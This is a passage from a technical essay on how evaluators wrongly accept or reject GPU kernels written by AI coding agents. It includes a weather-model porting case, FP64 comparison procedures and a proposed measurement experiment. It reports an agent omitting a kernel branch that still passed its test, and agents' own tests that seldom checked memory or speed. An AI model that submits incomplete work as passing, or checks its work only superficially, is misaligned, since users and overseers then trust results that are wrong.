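In the other, the evaluator did not reset the random seed before building the model that contained the new kernel. The reference and the kernel therefore used different random weights, and three kernels that were correct to within BF16 rounding appeared to have errors of about 140%. Two unrelated random outputs of the same typical size differ by about √2 times that size, or 141%, so an error close to this value suggests that the two programs received different data.

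Other errors were in the tooling around the test. One validator flagged every kernel as cheating without testing any of them. A home-made timing loop let the GPU slow down between trials, which led the researchers to withdraw a real speedup. They caught four of the ten errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole process. The ten are only the errors they noticed in one small project, so the count doesn't estimate how often evaluators fail in general.

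An evaluator with no bugs in its own code can also fail a correct kernel. Shi saw this with Liger-Kernel, where the reference was often less accurate than the kernel. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, where they used Claude Code to move a Japanese weather model called CReSS from CPUs to GPUs. They simulated a September 2022 typhoon on a CPU and saved the inputs and outputs of the 162 parts of the program that the simulation used. Each part became a GPU kernel, which had to reproduce the saved outputs to within a relative error of 0.00001.

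Five kernels exceeded the tolerance, each at a single value. In three of them, a tiny difference changed the outcome of an if-statement. One of these kernels applies a correction when the air temperature is at or below 233.16 kelvin. The CPU calculated 233.16002 and skipped the correction, while the GPU calculated 233.16000, the neighbouring FP32 number, and applied it. In a fourth kernel, small differences between the CPU's and GPU's versions of functions such as the exponential grew when the kernel subtracted nearly equal numbers.

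The fifth case resembles the mistake with the convolutions. The reference value was exactly zero, and the GPU's value was off by 0.000000019. The evaluator divided this difference by 10⁻²⁰, which gave a relative error of about two trillion.

Hoshino and colleagues discussed all five with the developers of the weather model, who judged the differences acceptable for this simulation. They also ran the complete program on the GPU for 360 time steps. The highest and lowest pressure deviations agreed with the reference values to within 0.006%, inside the 0.01% limit. AMD also called its failing HIP kernels "numerically acceptable", but Hoshino and colleagues show which value was off, by how much and why.

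The same project produced a false acceptance. An agent left a branch out of one kernel, but the kernel still passed its test because the saved inputs did not trigger that branch. Those inputs came from the last time the simulation ran that part of the program. The fault appeared only when the researchers ran the whole simulation.

### How much a rejection proves

The chance that a rejected kernel is really wrong depends on how many wrong kernels there were to begin with. In their study of six evaluators, Li and colleagues found that each rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the kernels that passed their audit. Suppose an evaluator rejects 5.2% of good kernels and 90% of wrong ones:

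| Share of finished kernels that are wrong | Good kernels rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong kernels rejected, per 1,000 | Chance that a rejected kernel is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 180 | 81% |
| 5% | 49 | 45 | 48% |
| 1% | 51 | 9 | 15% |

As agents improve, a larger share of the remaining rejections will be the evaluator's mistakes, unless evaluators improve too. AMD's evaluator must wrongly reject a much smaller share of good HIP kernels than the evaluator in this example, because it rejected fewer than 1% of HIP kernels in total. But those rejections number only about five and could all be right or all be wrong, so someone has to examine the kernels to find out.

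### Settling one disputed kernel

Five kernels are few enough to examine individually. The following steps would settle most disputes:

1. Rerun both checks from a clean state. Compile the kernel again in a new process, without saved tuning choices, and set the same random seed immediately before building each model. Run the reference against itself and send a known good kernel through the same test. If either fails, repair the evaluator before judging anything else.
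2. Compare both the kernel and the reference with an FP64 calculation. All three must start from the same inputs, already rounded to the kernel's format, or the test will blame the kernel for rounding that happened before it started.
3. Vary the shape and the data type. Include sizes such as 1,023 that do not fill a whole block.
4. Repeat the run. Call the kernel several times in one process, then again in new processes, and record the tuning setting each time.

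The FP64 comparison usually decides the matter:

| Kernel's distance from FP64 | Reference's distance from FP64 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The reference is inaccurate and the kernel is correct |
| Large | Small | The kernel is wrong |
| Small | Small | The tolerance is too tight |
| Large | Large | The input magnifies rounding errors, or the FP64 program computes something else |

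"Small" still needs a definition, and a calculated limit is one option. For FP32, Li and colleagues use a simpler rule based on the reference's own rounding error. They run the reference in FP32 and FP64 on the same input and take the 99th percentile of the differences between the outputs. The absolute allowance is four times that value, and they set the relative allowance in the same way. If the relative allowance exceeds 0.001, they give no verdict because the reference is too inaccurate to judge by.

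FP64 does not help if the reference has the wrong formula. The AMD GELU implementation that computed ReLU would have been wrong in any format. Checking a few values by hand, or testing a property that the answer must have, can catch such errors. Agarwal and colleagues check that softmax rows add up to 1 and that the kernel fills as much of its output as the reference does. Together, these checks would have exposed the kernel that applied softmax to pieces of a row and the one that filled only 0.3% of its output.

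Rerunning the kernel in FP32 instead of BF16 helps separate rounding error from a wrong formula. FP32 rounds far more finely, so a rounding error of 0.03 in BF16 should almost disappear. If the error is still about 0.03, the kernel is probably using a wrong formula. This test works only if the whole kernel uses FP32. An accumulator that stays in BF16, or a matrix multiplication that Triton rounds to TF32, would keep the rounding error large.

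Changing the input shape also helps distinguish rounding error from a bug. Random rounding errors grow slowly as a sum gets longer, whereas a missing mask makes the error jump suddenly at sizes that do not fill a block. In Sarkar's faulty softmax, the error vanished whenever the row filled its block exactly.

Rarer faults take more runs to catch. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run out of ten. If the output changes only in its last digits between runs, atomic additions may be the cause. Larger changes suggest a race or leftover data.

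Some disputes will remain, such as the one over the temperature threshold in the weather model. An FP64 calculation could show which side of 233.16 the true value was on, but either result is within the rounding error of FP32. The people who use the program then have to decide which result to accept, preferably after running the whole program with both versions. They should write the decision into the specification so that later agents and evaluators apply the same rule.

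### An experiment that would measure the frequency

Settling individual disputes would not show how often agents miss errors. To measure that, researchers would need a set of agent sessions with complete records of the agents' own checks, and several evaluators to re-test the same finished kernels from those sessions.

The record would have to include every test an agent ran, with the exact kernel version, inputs, tolerance and result, and the agent's final statement about whether the kernel works. Researchers could then choose between the explanations that AMD's results do not rule out.

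Deng and colleagues have come closest to such a record. They kept the agents' full traces and examined 103 of them. In 94, the agents had written their own tests, with 5,532 checks in total. About 56% of the checks concerned results and 28% concerned structure, such as shapes. Fewer than 2% concerned memory, speed or the amount of data sent between GPUs. Of the 11 runs that failed a test of these requirements, only one had included any check of them. A similar count for kernels could show how many checks used FP8, an awkward size or a second call.

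The evaluators should differ in method. One could apply a fixed tolerance, another could calculate the limits, and a third could use harder inputs with checks that need no tolerance. People would then apply the procedure above to every kernel on which the evaluators disagreed. They should also examine a random sample of the kernels that every evaluator accepted, because the evaluators may all miss the same fault. The results should list crashes, unsupported data types and silent errors separately.

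If about 1% of finished kernels are wrong, measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 kernels for each agent. Repeated attempts at one operation tend to fail together, so the new experiment would need many more operations than AMD's 24, not just more attempts. At AMD's limit of one hour per kernel, the sessions would take up to 1,500 GPU-hours for each agent, plus re-testing time.
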